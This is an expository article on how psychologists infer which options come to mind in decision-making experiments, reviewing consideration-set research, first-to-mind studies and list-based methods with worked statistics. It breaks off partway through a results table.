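# Measuring what comes to mind in option-generation experiments

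## What a consideration set is and why it must be inferred

Option generation is the part of decision making in which people come up with things they might do. Psychologists were late to study it. Most laboratory studies of choice give people a set of options, such as two lotteries or a row of buttons, and record which one they take. Outside the laboratory, people usually have no such list. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) gives the example of a traveller who misses a train and has to decide how to spend the time until the next one. Most of what the traveller could do will never occur to them, and option-generation experiments try to find out which few things do.

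Researchers cannot directly observe which options come to mind, however. They have to infer these options from people's choices, what people say and how fast they say it.

### From option space to choice

The psychologist Jonathan Phillips describes a typical open-ended problem in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (2017). A driver is on the way to catch a flight when the car breaks down. The driver might call a friend, hail a taxi or look for a bus. They might also bang on the engine, sell the car in exchange for a lift, or hijack the next vehicle that passes.

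The option space is all the actions the driver could take, whether or not anyone thinks of them. It has no obvious limit, since every action has endless variants. A few of these actions come to mind, meaning the driver retrieves them from memory or constructs them on the spot, however briefly. The driver then weighs some of them, for example by comparing the price of a taxi with the nuisance of asking a friend, and chooses one. If a researcher asks afterwards what the driver thought of, the driver reports a list.

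The consideration set consists of the options that came to mind before the choice, including any that the driver rejected at once. Suppose a taxi, a friend, a bus and a hijacking all came to mind, and the driver dropped the hijacking within half a second, weighed the other three and took the taxi. The consideration set has four members, although the driver weighed only three, and a list the driver gives later might include any number of the four. The set can also contain things outside the option space, such as an action that turns out to be impossible. Kalis and colleagues imagine someone who plans to see a painting at the Rijksmuseum tomorrow without knowing that the museum will be closed.

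A researcher can learn little about the set from the choice itself, because a driver who took a taxi may have thought of nothing else or of ten other things. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (2026) makes this point more generally about research on how people sample possibilities in thought, describing choices as a step removed from the sampling because they give the researcher only its final result. Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence when the alternatives are on a screen, but it is of little use when they exist only in the driver's head.

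### Where the term comes from

The idea began in research on shopping. Paulssen, in *The Consideration Set* (2000), traces it to a remark by the marketing scholar John Howard in 1963 that a buyer probably considers fewer brands than the market offers. Howard and Jagdish Sheth made the idea part of a theory of buyer behaviour in their 1969 book, calling it the "evoked set". In a summary written shortly before the book came out, they describe this set as a fraction of the brands the buyer knows, which are themselves a fraction of those on sale. The set can include different sorts of product. Someone who wants a drink may be choosing among Sanka coffee, Ovaltine and Tetley's tea.

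Why would a sensible buyer ignore most of the market? Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, answered that thinking has a cost. In their model a buyer who already considers *n* brands, and has tried or looked into one more, adds it to the set only if

E[max(u₁, …, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > dₙ₊₁

Here each *u* is the satisfaction, net of price, that a brand would give on a particular occasion, E is the expected value, and *d* is the effort of considering one more brand each time. The left side is how much the extra brand is expected to improve the buyer's best choice. A wine that is usually a poor choice can still belong in the set. Their example is retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin, which is the best bottle for a few dinners and the wrong one for most. Sets are still small. The market then had more than 30 shampoos, and the median buyer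 considered four. They also cite an earlier analysis by Hauser in which knowing the consideration sets accounted for 78 percent of the explainable uncertainty about what people chose, and preferences among the brands in the set accounted for the other 22 percent.

The measured size of a consideration set depends on the method. In the figures Hauser and Wernerfelt collected for beer, two studies that counted the brands people bought over a year or two gave averages of 3.0 and 2.6, while two sources that measured consideration gave 7.0 and 6.9. The wording of the question also affects the size. In *Consideration set measurement*, an experiment with 114 undergraduates, definitions tied to a specific situation produced smaller sets that matched reported purchases better.

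Definitions of the consideration set differ on whether it includes options that a person thought of and dismissed, and this matters more for moral questions than for beer. The 1969 theory, as Paulssen reports it, limited the evoked set to brands that the buyer would find acceptable for the next purchase, and Hauser and Wernerfelt counted the brands that a buyer considers seriously, so both exclude a brand that the buyer thought of and dismissed. Psychologists have since broadened the definition. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues take the term from Howard and Sheth but ask people to include whatever they quickly rejected. Their definition includes a hijacking that crossed the driver's mind and horrified them, while the older ones exclude it.

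Kalis and her colleagues found decision psychologists using the word "option" in at least four ways. One study of police officers counted the statement "I think the suspect has a gun" as an option because it bore on the officers' goal. A study of basketball counted different ways of throwing the ball, by speed, angle and spin. Kalis and her colleagues proposed defining options as mental "representations of candidates for goal-directed action". An option in their sense exists only once somebody has thought of it, so it corresponds to a member of the consideration set. In the wider and more common sense, an option is any course of action open to someone, and most options go unnoticed. The two vocabularies have since partly merged. For example, *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025) uses the term "action consideration set" where people face many possible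 actions that nobody has listed for them.

### What a list of options measures

On the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017), in a version of the airport story, the candidate actions include sneaking onto public transport. Suppose that a researcher puts the problem to 1,000 people, asks them afterwards to list everything that came to mind, and finds that 180 of them mention sneaking onto a bus. For that to happen the option had to come to mind, the person had to remember it, and the person had to be willing to write it down. The chance of a report is therefore a product:

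P(reported) = P(came to mind) × P(remembered, if it came to mind) × P(disclosed, if remembered)

The researcher observes only the left side. Three invented groups show how little that settles.

| Group of 1,000 people | Thought of sneaking onto a bus | Remembered it | Reported it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom think of it | 200 | 180 | 180 | 0.20 × 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.18 |
| Think of it and keep quiet | 900 | 720 | 180 | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.18 |
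| Think of it and forget | 900 | 180 | 180 | 0.90 × 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.18 |

In the first group most people never had the idea. In the other two nearly everyone did. The lists come out the same.

Comparing the bus with an innocent option does not remove the problem. Suppose everyone in each group thinks of a taxi and nine in ten remember it, so 900 people in each group report it. Both groups then report sneaking onto the bus one fifth as often as the taxi. In the first group it also came to mind one fifth as often, but in the second it came to mind nine tenths as often, and reluctance to admit it accounts for most of the gap. Inferring how often the two options came to mind from these reports therefore requires a linking assumption, a premise that connects what the researcher measured to what the researcher infers. Here the assumption is that people remember and disclose both options equally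 well.

The formula also assumes that people report only what came to mind before they chose. Someone writing a list may think of a new option halfway through and believe they had thought of it before choosing. If 5 percent of the 800 people in the first group who had not thought of the bus before choosing made this mistake, they would add 40 reports, raising the total from 180 to 220 with no change in what anyone had considered.

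### Three explanations of a missing immoral option

When a person's list contains no immoral option, the formula allows three explanations: no such option came to mind, one did but the person forgot it, or one did but the person withheld it.

Everyday experience supports the first explanation. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice*, an essay on the moral psychology of animal ethics, points out that people deciding how to spend their spare time do not consider burning parked cars or making fun of homeless people, and that nobody regards this as a failure of imagination. Phillips, in TheScienceBreaker, takes a similar view of the stranded driver. He argues that people start from a small set of actions they treat as real possibilities, rather than going through everything technically possible and rejecting the bad ideas. The hijacking is usually not in that set.

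*Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference paper in philosophy, defines options as courses of behaviour that agents represent and take to be feasible for themselves. On that account, an action can be missing because the person never imagined it, or because they imagined it and took it to be out of reach. The paper's example is someone who can picture becoming a doctor but whose view of themselves rules it out. A driver who pictures the hijacking and thinks "I could never do that" is in a similar position. The hijacking came to mind, so it belongs to the consideration set in the broad sense, but it was not an option under the paper's definition.

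Forgetting is another possible explanation, and it is hard to rule out. Morris and colleagues accept that people may not remember perfectly how they decided. People may also forget some options more than others. The driver spent a minute on the taxi and the friend, but half a second on the hijacking. If brief thoughts are easier to forget, and people reject immoral options faster than dull ones, then immoral options will be missing from lists more often, even when everybody is trying to be candid.

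People may also think of an option but not report it. One reason is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Another is that people share expectations about which thoughts are worth mentioning. A driver may leave out both the hijacking and banging on the engine because neither was ever a serious plan.

It matters which explanation is right because they imply different things about the driver. A driver who never thought of sneaking onto the bus hasn't rejected the idea and may well do it when a friend suggests it, whereas one who thought of it and turned it down has a reason against it, which a more urgent flight might or might not outweigh.

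### Common options and good options

If immoral options do fail to come to mind, something other than their immorality may be the cause. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do, from prescriptive norms, which concern what is good or right to do. Social psychologists often speak of injunctive norms, meaning what people approve of and expect. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) give the example of a library, where the fact that most people speak quietly is a descriptive norm and the belief that most people approve of speaking quietly is an injunctive one. The two usually agree, but they differ when, for instance, people approve of sustainable consumption but think that few practise it.

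Ordinary judgements mix how common something is with how good it is. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), asked separate groups for the average, the ideal and the normal amount of 20 everyday things. People put the average amount of television at four hours a day and the normal amount at about three, and across the 20 items the average and the ideal each helped to predict what people called normal. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, found the same mixture when they asked for the first number that came to mind. They then invented a hobby and showed people how long others spent on it and how healthy each amount was. A model that multiplied commonness by goodness fitted the answers better than one that added them.

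Because the two values are multiplied, a very low value for either one keeps the product low. Hijacking a car is both rare and wrong, so its absence from the driver's thoughts could be due to its rarity alone. Sneaking onto a bus is wrong but not especially rare, so it is the more informative case. The experiment is not direct evidence about cases like these, since its participants thought of amounts of time, and "good" meant healthy. In a review, *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) extend the pattern to actions, concluding that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable.

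A prescriptive norm can also affect more than one part of the formula. The belief that fare-dodging is wrong may keep a person from thinking of it or from admitting to the thought. Either effect lowers the report rate, so finding that people list wrong actions less often than equally common innocent ones does not show whether the norm affected what came to mind, what people reported, or both.

### Whether an option must be a conscious thought

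Researchers disagree about what coming to mind requires. For Bear and colleagues it means entering conscious awareness, and Morris and colleagues likewise write that of all the possibilities "just a few surface into consciousness". Kalis and colleagues require only that an action representation serve as a candidate for action, which it can do without the person being aware of it. They exclude fully automatic behaviour, such as reading a word that appears in front of you, because it involves no decision and therefore no options. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, draw a related distinction between explicit reasoning about what is possible and an implicit representation that people use by default.

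Some of this is a choice of vocabulary. Kalis and her colleagues say their definitions come from conceptual analysis and are meant to guide later experiments. But the choice affects what a list can show, because people can list only what they noticed. If the consideration set includes unconscious candidates, the second factor in the formula is close to zero for those candidates, however honest the person is, and an option's absence from the list is weak evidence that the person never considered it. If the set includes only conscious thoughts, lists are better evidence, but implicit representations become harder to use. For example, a driver might treat hijacking as possible, in some implicit sense, without ever having thought of it.

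## Asking people what came to mind

The simplest way to learn which options came to mind is to ask people. Researchers do this in four ways, which differ in when they ask and how much of the consideration set an answer can cover. The table applies each one to the stranded driver.

| Method | What the researcher says | What the researcher records | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thing that comes to mind | "Name the first thing you could do." | One answer | The person gives a good answer in place of the first one |
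| Thinking aloud | "Say whatever you are thinking while you decide." | Everything the person says before choosing | Speaking interferes with the decision |
| Listing afterwards | "List everything you considered, including what you rejected at once." | A list | The person has forgotten some options |
| Yes-or-no check | "Did calling a friend come to mind?" and so on for each option | A yes or no for every option the researcher names | The question suggests the option |

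The first three are free-generation tasks, in which people come up with the answers themselves. In the yes-or-no check, the researcher supplies the options.

### The first thing that comes to mind

People who have to name the first thing that comes to mind have little time to forget or reconsider it. But the researcher learns about only one member of the consideration set. A driver who says "taxi" may have thought of the hijacking a second later.

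Bear and colleagues asked this question in two experiments. The first experiment covered 40 everyday quantities. One group of 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount for 20 of them, and nobody estimated both. Another 100 people saw phrases such as "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day" beside a five-second countdown and typed the first number that came to mind. The researchers told them that there was no correct answer, and accepted numbers that arrived after the countdown had ended. These are the mean answers for five of the quantities:

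| Quantity | Average | Ideal | First number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on a high-school exam | 33.0 | 2.2 | 19.5 |
| Lies told a week | 9.6 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| Times a person cheats on a partner in a lifetime | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Drinks a fraternity member has in a weekend | 11.1 | 6.6 | 15.6 |

The first number lay between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 quantities, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The researchers also fitted a regression to the logarithms of the answers, which gave the average a weight of 0.77 and the ideal a weight of 0.18. If two quantities have the same ideal but one has a 10 percent higher average, the regression predicts that that one's first number will be about 8 percent higher. A 10 percent higher ideal adds only about 2 percent. The first number therefore depended mostly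 on beliefs about what is common, although including the ideal clearly improved the regression's fit.

The wrongness of a behaviour did not reliably lower the first number. That number was far below the average for exam cheating, slightly below it for lies, and above it for infidelity. Only about 50 people answered each question, so some of this variation is noise.

### Multiplying frequency by goodness

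In their second experiment, Bear and colleagues controlled what people knew about frequency and goodness. They called their invented hobby "flubbing" and showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 other people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade from A+ to D− beside each amount. Half the participants read that doctors advise people to flub as much as possible, and the other half read that anything beyond a few minutes a week carries serious risks. Within each half, some people saw amounts that clustered around 45 minutes and others saw two clusters, around 35 and 75. The researchers then asked participants, without warning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind.

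The answers averaged 60.5 minutes when flubbing was healthy and 33.8 when it was harmful. People's estimates of the average amount they had seen differed much less, at 49.5 and 40.8.

The researchers compared three models of how likely a number of minutes, x, is to come to mind. Stat(x) is how common that number was, Ideal(x) is how good it was, and C is a small constant that gives every number some chance. A lower negative log likelihood means a better fit.

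| Model | Formula | Adjustable numbers | Negative log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | Stat(x) + C | 1 | 1,674 |
| Adding | w₁ × Stat(x) + w₂ × Ideal(x) + C | 5 | 1,642 |
| Multiplying | Stat(x) × Ideal(x) + C | 3 | 1,567 |

The multiplying model fitted best even though the adding model had two more adjustable parameters. After a correction for those parameters, the evidence favoured the multiplying model over the adding model by a ratio of more than 10³², and over the model using frequency alone by more than 10⁴⁴.

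When flubbing was healthy, the researchers defined goodness as

Ideal(x) = e^(c(x − 80)) + b, for x below 80, and 1 otherwise

Here c sets how steeply goodness falls below the top grade, and b is the goodness that even a bad amount has. When flubbing was harmful, they used the mirror image, with 20 − x in place of x − 80. The best-fitting values were c = 0.084, b = 0.047 and C = 0.0005.

For example, some people saw amounts clustered around 45 minutes and read that flubbing was healthy. In what they saw, 45 minutes was about 1.6 times as common as 60. But Ideal(x) is about 0.10 at 45 minutes and 0.23 at 60, so the model makes 60 about a third more likely to come to mind. The adding model differs most from this one for amounts that are good but rare. An amount of 100 minutes has the highest possible goodness, but hardly anyone flubbed for that long. If people add commonness and goodness, 100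 can come to mind because of its goodness alone, but if they multiply them, it is very unlikely to.

Bear and colleagues tested whether any extra fact about the amounts would have changed the answers, with 101 more people and amounts around 45 minutes. Half learned how healthy each amount was, with longer times being worse, and half learned the altitude at which people had flubbed for that long. The first numbers that came to mind averaged 34.6 minutes with the health information and 41.2 with the altitudes. The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence for it (p = 0.038) is much weaker than in the main experiment.

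### First answers and random draws

People might also give first answers close to the ideal because they are wrong about what is common. Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz (2025), in *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"*, tested this with a fictional tool that came in different lengths. Some participants learned that longer tools worked better and others that shorter ones did. The researchers asked either for the first length that came to mind or for a prediction of the length of a tool picked at random. Afterwards everyone marked the best length on a slider. The true average was 40, and the adults' mean answers come from the study's supplementary tables:

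| Question | Longer is better | Shorter is better |
|---|---|---|
| First length that comes to mind | 72.5 | 22.0 |
| Length of a tool picked at random | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Best length, marked after the first-to-mind question | 97.8 | 3.4 |

Adults' first answers differed by about 50 points between the two conditions, while their predictions differed by only 6. So the adults had a good idea of which lengths were common but still thought first of one closer to the ideal. Children aged six to nine leaned towards the ideal on both questions.

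A second experiment is more relevant to immoral options. The researchers told people only what made the tools better or only what made them worse. Hearing only what made them worse had no significant effect on first answers at any age. A moral prohibition is also information about what is bad, so this result is a reason to doubt that prohibitions keep options from coming to mind. It is a weak reason because the adults' first answers were still 17 points apart in the expected direction, and individual answers varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

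### Requests for an example and requests for the best one

People can also mistake a question about what comes to mind for a question about what is good. Kim and Murphy (2011) raised this worry about research on categories. *Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?* (Foster-Hanson and Rhodes, 2019) summarises their concern that adults asked for "the best example" of a category sometimes think the researcher wants "the best one". When Kim and Murphy designed their studies to avoid this misreading, the preference for ideal members disappeared, and adults chose average members to represent the category.

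People can misread questions about options in the same way. Someone asked to name a thing the driver could do may think they are being asked for advice, and so leave out hijacking a car even if it was the first thing they thought of.

A rough calculation suggests that a misreading could explain the first answers about the tools. Suppose that 53 percent of the adults who learned that longer was better took the question as a request for the best length and answered about 98, while the rest answered about 44, like the people predicting a random draw. The group's average would then be about 72.5, as Kominsky and colleagues found, and the standard deviation would be 33, close to the 31 in their tables.

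The flubbing experiment is harder to explain this way. If some people gave a common amount and others gave the best one, the group's answers would roughly follow the adding model, which fitted worse. A subtler misreading would still fit the data, because people who looked for a good example among the amounts they remembered seeing would also give numbers that were both common and good.

Foster-Hanson and Rhodes avoided the ambiguity by asking about the two things separately. Their participants saw five cheetahs that differed in speed. Half gave a prize to the best cheetah, and the other half chose one to put in a book for a visitor from another planet who wanted to learn about cheetahs. A study of the stranded driver could likewise ask one group what the driver should do and another what came to mind first.

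### When bad things come to mind

Better things are not always more likely to come to mind. Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind? Samples from relevance-based feature spaces*, point out that someone asked to think of a crime is likely to think of murder and unlikely to think of jaywalking, although jaywalking is far less bad. They propose that people search for members of a category using the features that matter most for it. For meals this may be how good they taste, and for crimes how serious they are.

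To test this, they first asked 123 people to list ten members of each of several categories, such as zoo animals, holidays and jobs, as they came to mind. Other people described how pairs of members were alike or different, and the researchers took most of the features for each category from these descriptions. A third group rated how well each feature described each member. These ratings gave each zoo animal a position in a space with 30 dimensions, one for each feature. Animals came to mind more often if they were more striking or less quiet. How dangerous an animal was also predicted whether it came to mind, although danger is not usually a desirable feature.

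The researchers then measured how easily people could think in terms of each feature. They gave 300 people 30 seconds to list members of a category that had the feature, for example zoo animals with large feet for their size. They scored each answer as one divided by the number of seconds it took, then added up the scores, so answers that took 2, 4 and 5 seconds would total 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.95. Features that made listing easier tended to be better predictors of what had come to mind for the first group. The correlation was 0.61 across the seven categories in the analysis, and ranged from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants.

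A fuller study by Mills and Phillips (2023), *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces*, extended the finding to ad hoc categories, which people put together for a particular purpose, and applied the approach to a decision task. It also found that people could only partly control the effect, and that category members in the favoured parts of the space came to mind by default.

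If Mills and Phillips are right, the category a question names affects which options people think of. People asked for "ways to get to the airport" probably search by speed and cost, while people asked for "things a desperate traveller might do" probably search by how extreme an action is. Hijacking a car might come up early in answers to the second question but never in answers to the first. A researcher who asks only the first can learn what people think of when they think about transport, but not whether a desperate person would think of hijacking a car.

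### Thinking aloud during the decision

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever passes through their mind as they make a decision, and the researcher looks for options in the transcript. Ericsson and Simon (1980) give the classic defence of the method in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argue that people who think aloud put into words what they are already attending to in short-term memory, so they do not have to search for it or reconstruct it. They blamed the inaccurate reports in other research on questions about things people had never attended to, which forced people to infer what had gone on in their minds.

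The instructions therefore matter a great deal. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), the same two psychologists contrast thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thinking. A driver thinking aloud might mutter "taxi, no, too expensive, maybe Anna", whereas one who has to explain each step may start to favour options that are easy to justify.

*Methodological issues in judgment and decision-making research* compared spoken reports with a computer's record of which information people looked up. Thinking aloud changed how long people took, but not how much information they looked at, the pattern in which they looked at it, or the accuracy of their judgements. This is reassuring for decisions in which the information is already on a screen, but less so for the driver, who has to come up with the options, because saying "taxi" out loud might bring other kinds of transport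 to mind.

The best-known case against trusting self-reports is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes. People may be unaware of something that influenced their response, of the response itself, or that one affected the other. MIT lecture slides illustrate the argument with a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Many soon thought of making a pendulum, but few mentioned his hint when he asked where the idea had come from.

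The people in Maier's experiment were wrong about why they had the idea but right that they had it, and a consideration set needs only reports of which ideas people had. The same distinction applies to Nisbett and Wilson's most famous example, in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but never gave its position as a reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of that study, argues that people who cite it against introspection misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal.

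*Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) presents the dispute between the two pairs of authors as typical of the polarised debate about introspection. They disagree less about lists of options. Both accept that people often infer the causes of their behaviour instead of observing them. Nisbett and Wilson's doubt applies most directly to questions such as "Why didn't you consider the bus?", because a person who never thought of the bus can only guess at the answer.

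Whichever side is right, thinking aloud is limited by how slowly people speak. At 150 words a minute, "I could hijack that van" takes two seconds to say. If the driver rejects the idea in half a second, they may move on before they can say it, and the transcript will then contain only the taxi.

### Listing options afterwards

Morris and colleagues had participants list their thoughts after each decision rather than during it, so that the listing could not interfere with the decision. They gave participants eight spaces to list what they had considered, including foods they had rejected immediately, and asked them not to make up foods they could have thought of but hadn't.

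In a pilot of the method, 599 people imagined that someone had offered to cook them any meal they wanted that night. They had 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to say what they would ask for, and then listed the foods they had considered. The lists averaged 3.7 foods (95 percent confidence interval 3.5 to 3.9). Each extra second of thinking time was associated with 0.036 more foods (interval 0.012 to 0.060), or about 0.7 more over the 20 seconds between the shortest and longest deadlines.

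Morris and colleagues concluded that people can report afterwards which options came to mind. The pilot supports part of this. People who had longer to think listed more options, as they should if the lists reflect their thinking. But the effect was small. The standardised slope was 0.13, so the deadline accounted for less than 2 percent (0.13²) of the variation in list length.

The average length of the lists is also a weak check. Morris and colleagues pointed out that it agreed with the sizes Hauser and Wernerfelt had collected, but those sizes varied so much with the method that an average of either three or six foods would have agreed too.

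If the five groups were about the same size, the fitted line implies that people with 5 seconds listed about 3.3 foods and people with 25 seconds listed about 4.1. People could think of three dinners, choose one and type it within five seconds, but that is quick, so some of those foods may have occurred to them only when they saw the eight empty spaces.

Most importantly, the pilot counted the foods people listed but could not check whether those were the foods that had come to mind. If people thought of five foods on average and always forgot the one they rejected fastest, their lists would be one food short at every deadline but would still get longer with more time, so the pilot's results would look much the same. If people also tend to reject immoral options fast, the method would miss those options in particular. And people have no reason to hide that they thought of lasagne, so the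 pilot gives no information about how candid they are when an option is embarrassing.

### Checking each option

When the possible options are few and known in advance, the researcher can ask about each of them. Morris and colleagues did this in their experiments on how past rewards affect what comes to mind. Participants had 25 seconds to choose a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, and earned more for better answers. Then the twelve months appeared one at a time in random order, and participants said whether each had come to mind. The researchers told them beforehand that most participants could not consider every word in the time and that these answers would not affect their pay, which makes it easier to say that a month did not come to mind.

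This method relies less on memory, since it is usually easier to recognise a word than to recall it. It also records an explicit "no" for every option that did not come to mind, whereas a list just omits those options. But it requires a complete set of options, which exists for the months of the year but not for what a stranded driver could do.

It also puts ideas into people's heads. Someone who reads "February" may feel that they had thought of February. If *p* is the chance that an option came to mind, *h* the chance that a person who thought of it says yes, and *f* the chance that a person who did not think of it says yes anyway, then

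P(yes) = h × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose that *h* is 0.9, *f* is 0.05, and 80 percent of drivers think of a taxi. About 73 percent will say yes to the taxi, and almost all of them will be right. If only 1 percent think of hijacking a car, about 6 percent will say yes to that, and roughly 85 percent of them will be wrong. The same error rate therefore matters much more for rare options, and many immoral options are probably rare.

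A researcher can estimate *f* by including options that almost nobody would think of, such as hiring a camel, because nearly every yes to the camel is a mistake. The corrected estimate is

p = (P(yes) − f) / (h − f)

For the hijacking this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1 percent, which is correct. The correction assumes that people are as likely to wrongly say they thought of a hijacking as of a camel, and as willing to admit thinking of a hijacking as of a taxi. The first assumption is doubtful because a more plausible option is easier to mistake for one's own idea. If people are embarrassed to admit they thought of a hijacking, the second assumption fails and the corrected estimate is too low.

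## Estimating which options did not come to mind

To find out whether some property of an option, such as being pleasant or being wrong, affects its chance of coming to mind, a researcher needs to know about the options missing from a person's list as well as those on it. If nine out of ten foods on someone's list are foods they like, liking a food may make it more likely to come to mind, or the person may like nine out of ten foods in general.

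Morris and colleagues faced this problem in a study of how people choose what to cook for dinner. They asked 202 people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and that their doctor had told them to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed too much chewing. People had 30 seconds to decide what to cook. They then listed every food that had come to mind and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it in general and on how good it would be to make that night. The researchers excluded 17 people who skipped a rating or gave every food the same rating, which left 185.

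The odd restrictions separated two kinds of value. Cached value is a stored impression of how good an option has generally been, which takes almost no effort to look up. Context-specific value is what a person works out for the current situation. Steak might have a high cached value but a very low context-specific value for someone who has just had dental surgery. Morris and colleagues proposed that people use cached value to generate a few candidates and context-specific value to choose among them. In their simulations, agents with 1,000 possible actions and limited time earned the most by evaluating only the 2 to 12 actions with the highest cached values, as long as the two kinds of value were imperfectly correlated.

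The lists fitted the proposal. People rated 66 percent of the foods they listed above the midpoint for general liking and 13 percent below it, compared with 49 and 33 percent for suitability that night. Suitability mattered much more in the final choice, where people rated 85 percent of the chosen foods above the midpoint for suitability and 3 percent below it.

### From a list to the chance of coming to mind

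The 66 percent is the share of listed foods that people liked. The proposal concerns the reverse, which is the chance that a food comes to mind if the person likes it. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(came to mind | g, s) = P(g, s | came to mind) × P(came to mind) / P(g, s)

Here *g* is whether a food is high or low in general liking, and *s* is whether it is high or low in suitability. The researchers can calculate the first term on the right from the lists. P(came to mind) is the overall chance that a food comes to mind, and P(g, s) is the share of all foods that have a given combination of liking and suitability. The researchers don't know either of these quantities, because nobody has a list of all the foods each participant could have thought of.

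The overall chance drops out if we compare liked foods with disliked ones:

P(came to mind | liked) / P(came to mind | disliked) = [P(liked | came to mind) / P(disliked | came to mind)] ÷ [P(liked) / P(disliked)]

Morris and colleagues made two assumptions to draw their conclusion from the lists. The first is that nothing else that brings foods to mind is correlated with their value. They used it to treat P(came to mind) as constant, but that term is a single number anyway, so the assumption is needed only for the causal conclusion. If people like the foods they cook often, and think of foods because they cook them often, the lists will contain mostly liked foods even if liking has no influence on what comes to mind.

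Morris and colleagues checked this rival explanation in another study, with 105 people after exclusions, by also asking how often people ate each food. Liking still predicted which foods came to mind, with a coefficient of 0.13, compared with 0.047 for how often people ate the food. The researchers accept that this kind of design cannot rule out other rival explanations.

The second assumption is that each of the four combinations of high or low liking and high or low suitability makes up a quarter of all foods. P(g, s) is then the same for every combination, so the chance that a food comes to mind is proportional to its combination's share of the list. The result depends heavily on this assumption. The table leaves out foods that people rated exactly at the midpoint.

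| Share of all foods that the person likes | Liked foods for each disliked one | How many times likelier a liked food is to come to mind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 84% | 5.3 | 1.0 |

If people like and dislike equal numbers of foods, a liked food is about five times as likely to come to mind as a disliked one. If they like 70 percent of foods, it is only about twice as likely. If they like 84 percent, a random draw from all foods would produce, on average, the same share of liked foods as their lists.

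The researchers' own analysis starts from a ratio smaller than five because they randomly assigned half of the foods at the midpoint to the high group and half to the low group. This changes 66 and 13 percent to about 76 and 24 percent, a ratio of roughly 3.3. Their regression coefficient of 0.26 for general liking expresses the same result. Each participant contributed four numbers, one for each combination's share of the list, and 0.26 is the average difference between a liked combination's share and a disliked one's. Because there are two of each, the total share of liked foods was 0.52 larger than that of disliked foods, which again gives 76 and 24 percent. The regression therefore measures what was on the lists precisely but gives no information about the foods that were missing. If people like 70 percent of foods, adjusting for that lowers the ratio from 3.3 to 1.4.

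Morris and colleagues defend the 50 percent guess in two conflicting ways. In one passage of their supplement, they argue that rewards in real life tend to be skewed so that most are below average, which would make the guess safe. In another, they say that food values probably have the opposite skew and that the guess is therefore conservative. But if most foods are above average, the guess exaggerates the effect of liking. A researcher could test the guess for dinners by drawing a few hundred dishes at random from cookbooks and asking the same participants to rate them.

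### Immoral options are harder to count

No existing source lists everything a stranded driver could do. The number of options has no obvious limit and depends on how finely a researcher divides them. Taking a taxi might count as one action or as a separate action for each taxi firm, and hijacking the next van might count as a different action from hijacking the next car.

Suppose that 95 percent of the actions on drivers' lists are permissible and 5 percent are wrong. If 5 percent of all possible actions are wrong, then a permissible action is as likely to come to mind as a wrong one. If half are wrong, a permissible action is 19 times as likely to come to mind as a wrong one, and if 90 percent are wrong, it is 171 times as likely. We cannot tell from the lists which of these answers is correct.

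The first assumption is also less plausible for actions than for foods, because wrong actions are often rare, difficult or dangerous too. The calculation also counts any wrong action that people think of but do not report as one that did not come to mind.

A researcher can avoid counting the available actions by comparing two situations in which they are the same. Suppose wrong actions make up 5 percent of the lists when the driver is going on holiday and 10 percent when the driver is going to a parent's deathbed. The odds that a listed action is wrong rise from 1:19 to 1:9, a factor of about 2.1. The number of available wrong actions is the same in both situations, so it cancels out. The comparison measures how much urgency changes the lists, but not how rarely wrong actions come to mind in the first place. People may also be more willing to admit thinking of a wrong action when they have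 a good excuse for it.

### Twelve months with random values

The more complete remedy is to use a problem whose options the researcher can count. Morris and colleagues did this with the months of the year, in the experiments that used the yes-or-no check. For each participant, they randomly paired the twelve months with rewards of 1 to 12 points. Participants learned the rewards over 132 trials. In each trial, they picked one of two months, earned its points and saw what both were worth. They then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, a task unrelated to the rewards. The best answer is May.

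This design makes both assumptions true. Each value belongs to exactly one month, so the researchers know the base rates. They assign the values at random, so a month that people think of easily for other reasons, such as December, is as likely to be worth 1 point as 12. But the letters in a month's name are fixed. If May, whose third letter is Y, often comes to mind, the researchers cannot tell whether the letter or something else about May is responsible. Morris and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about whether late letters bring months to mind.

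They ran the experiment three times, with small changes in the third.

| Experiment | Recruited | Analysed | Change in log-odds of coming to mind, per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 502 | 324 | 0.032 |
| Preregistered replication | 605 | 373 | 0.021 |
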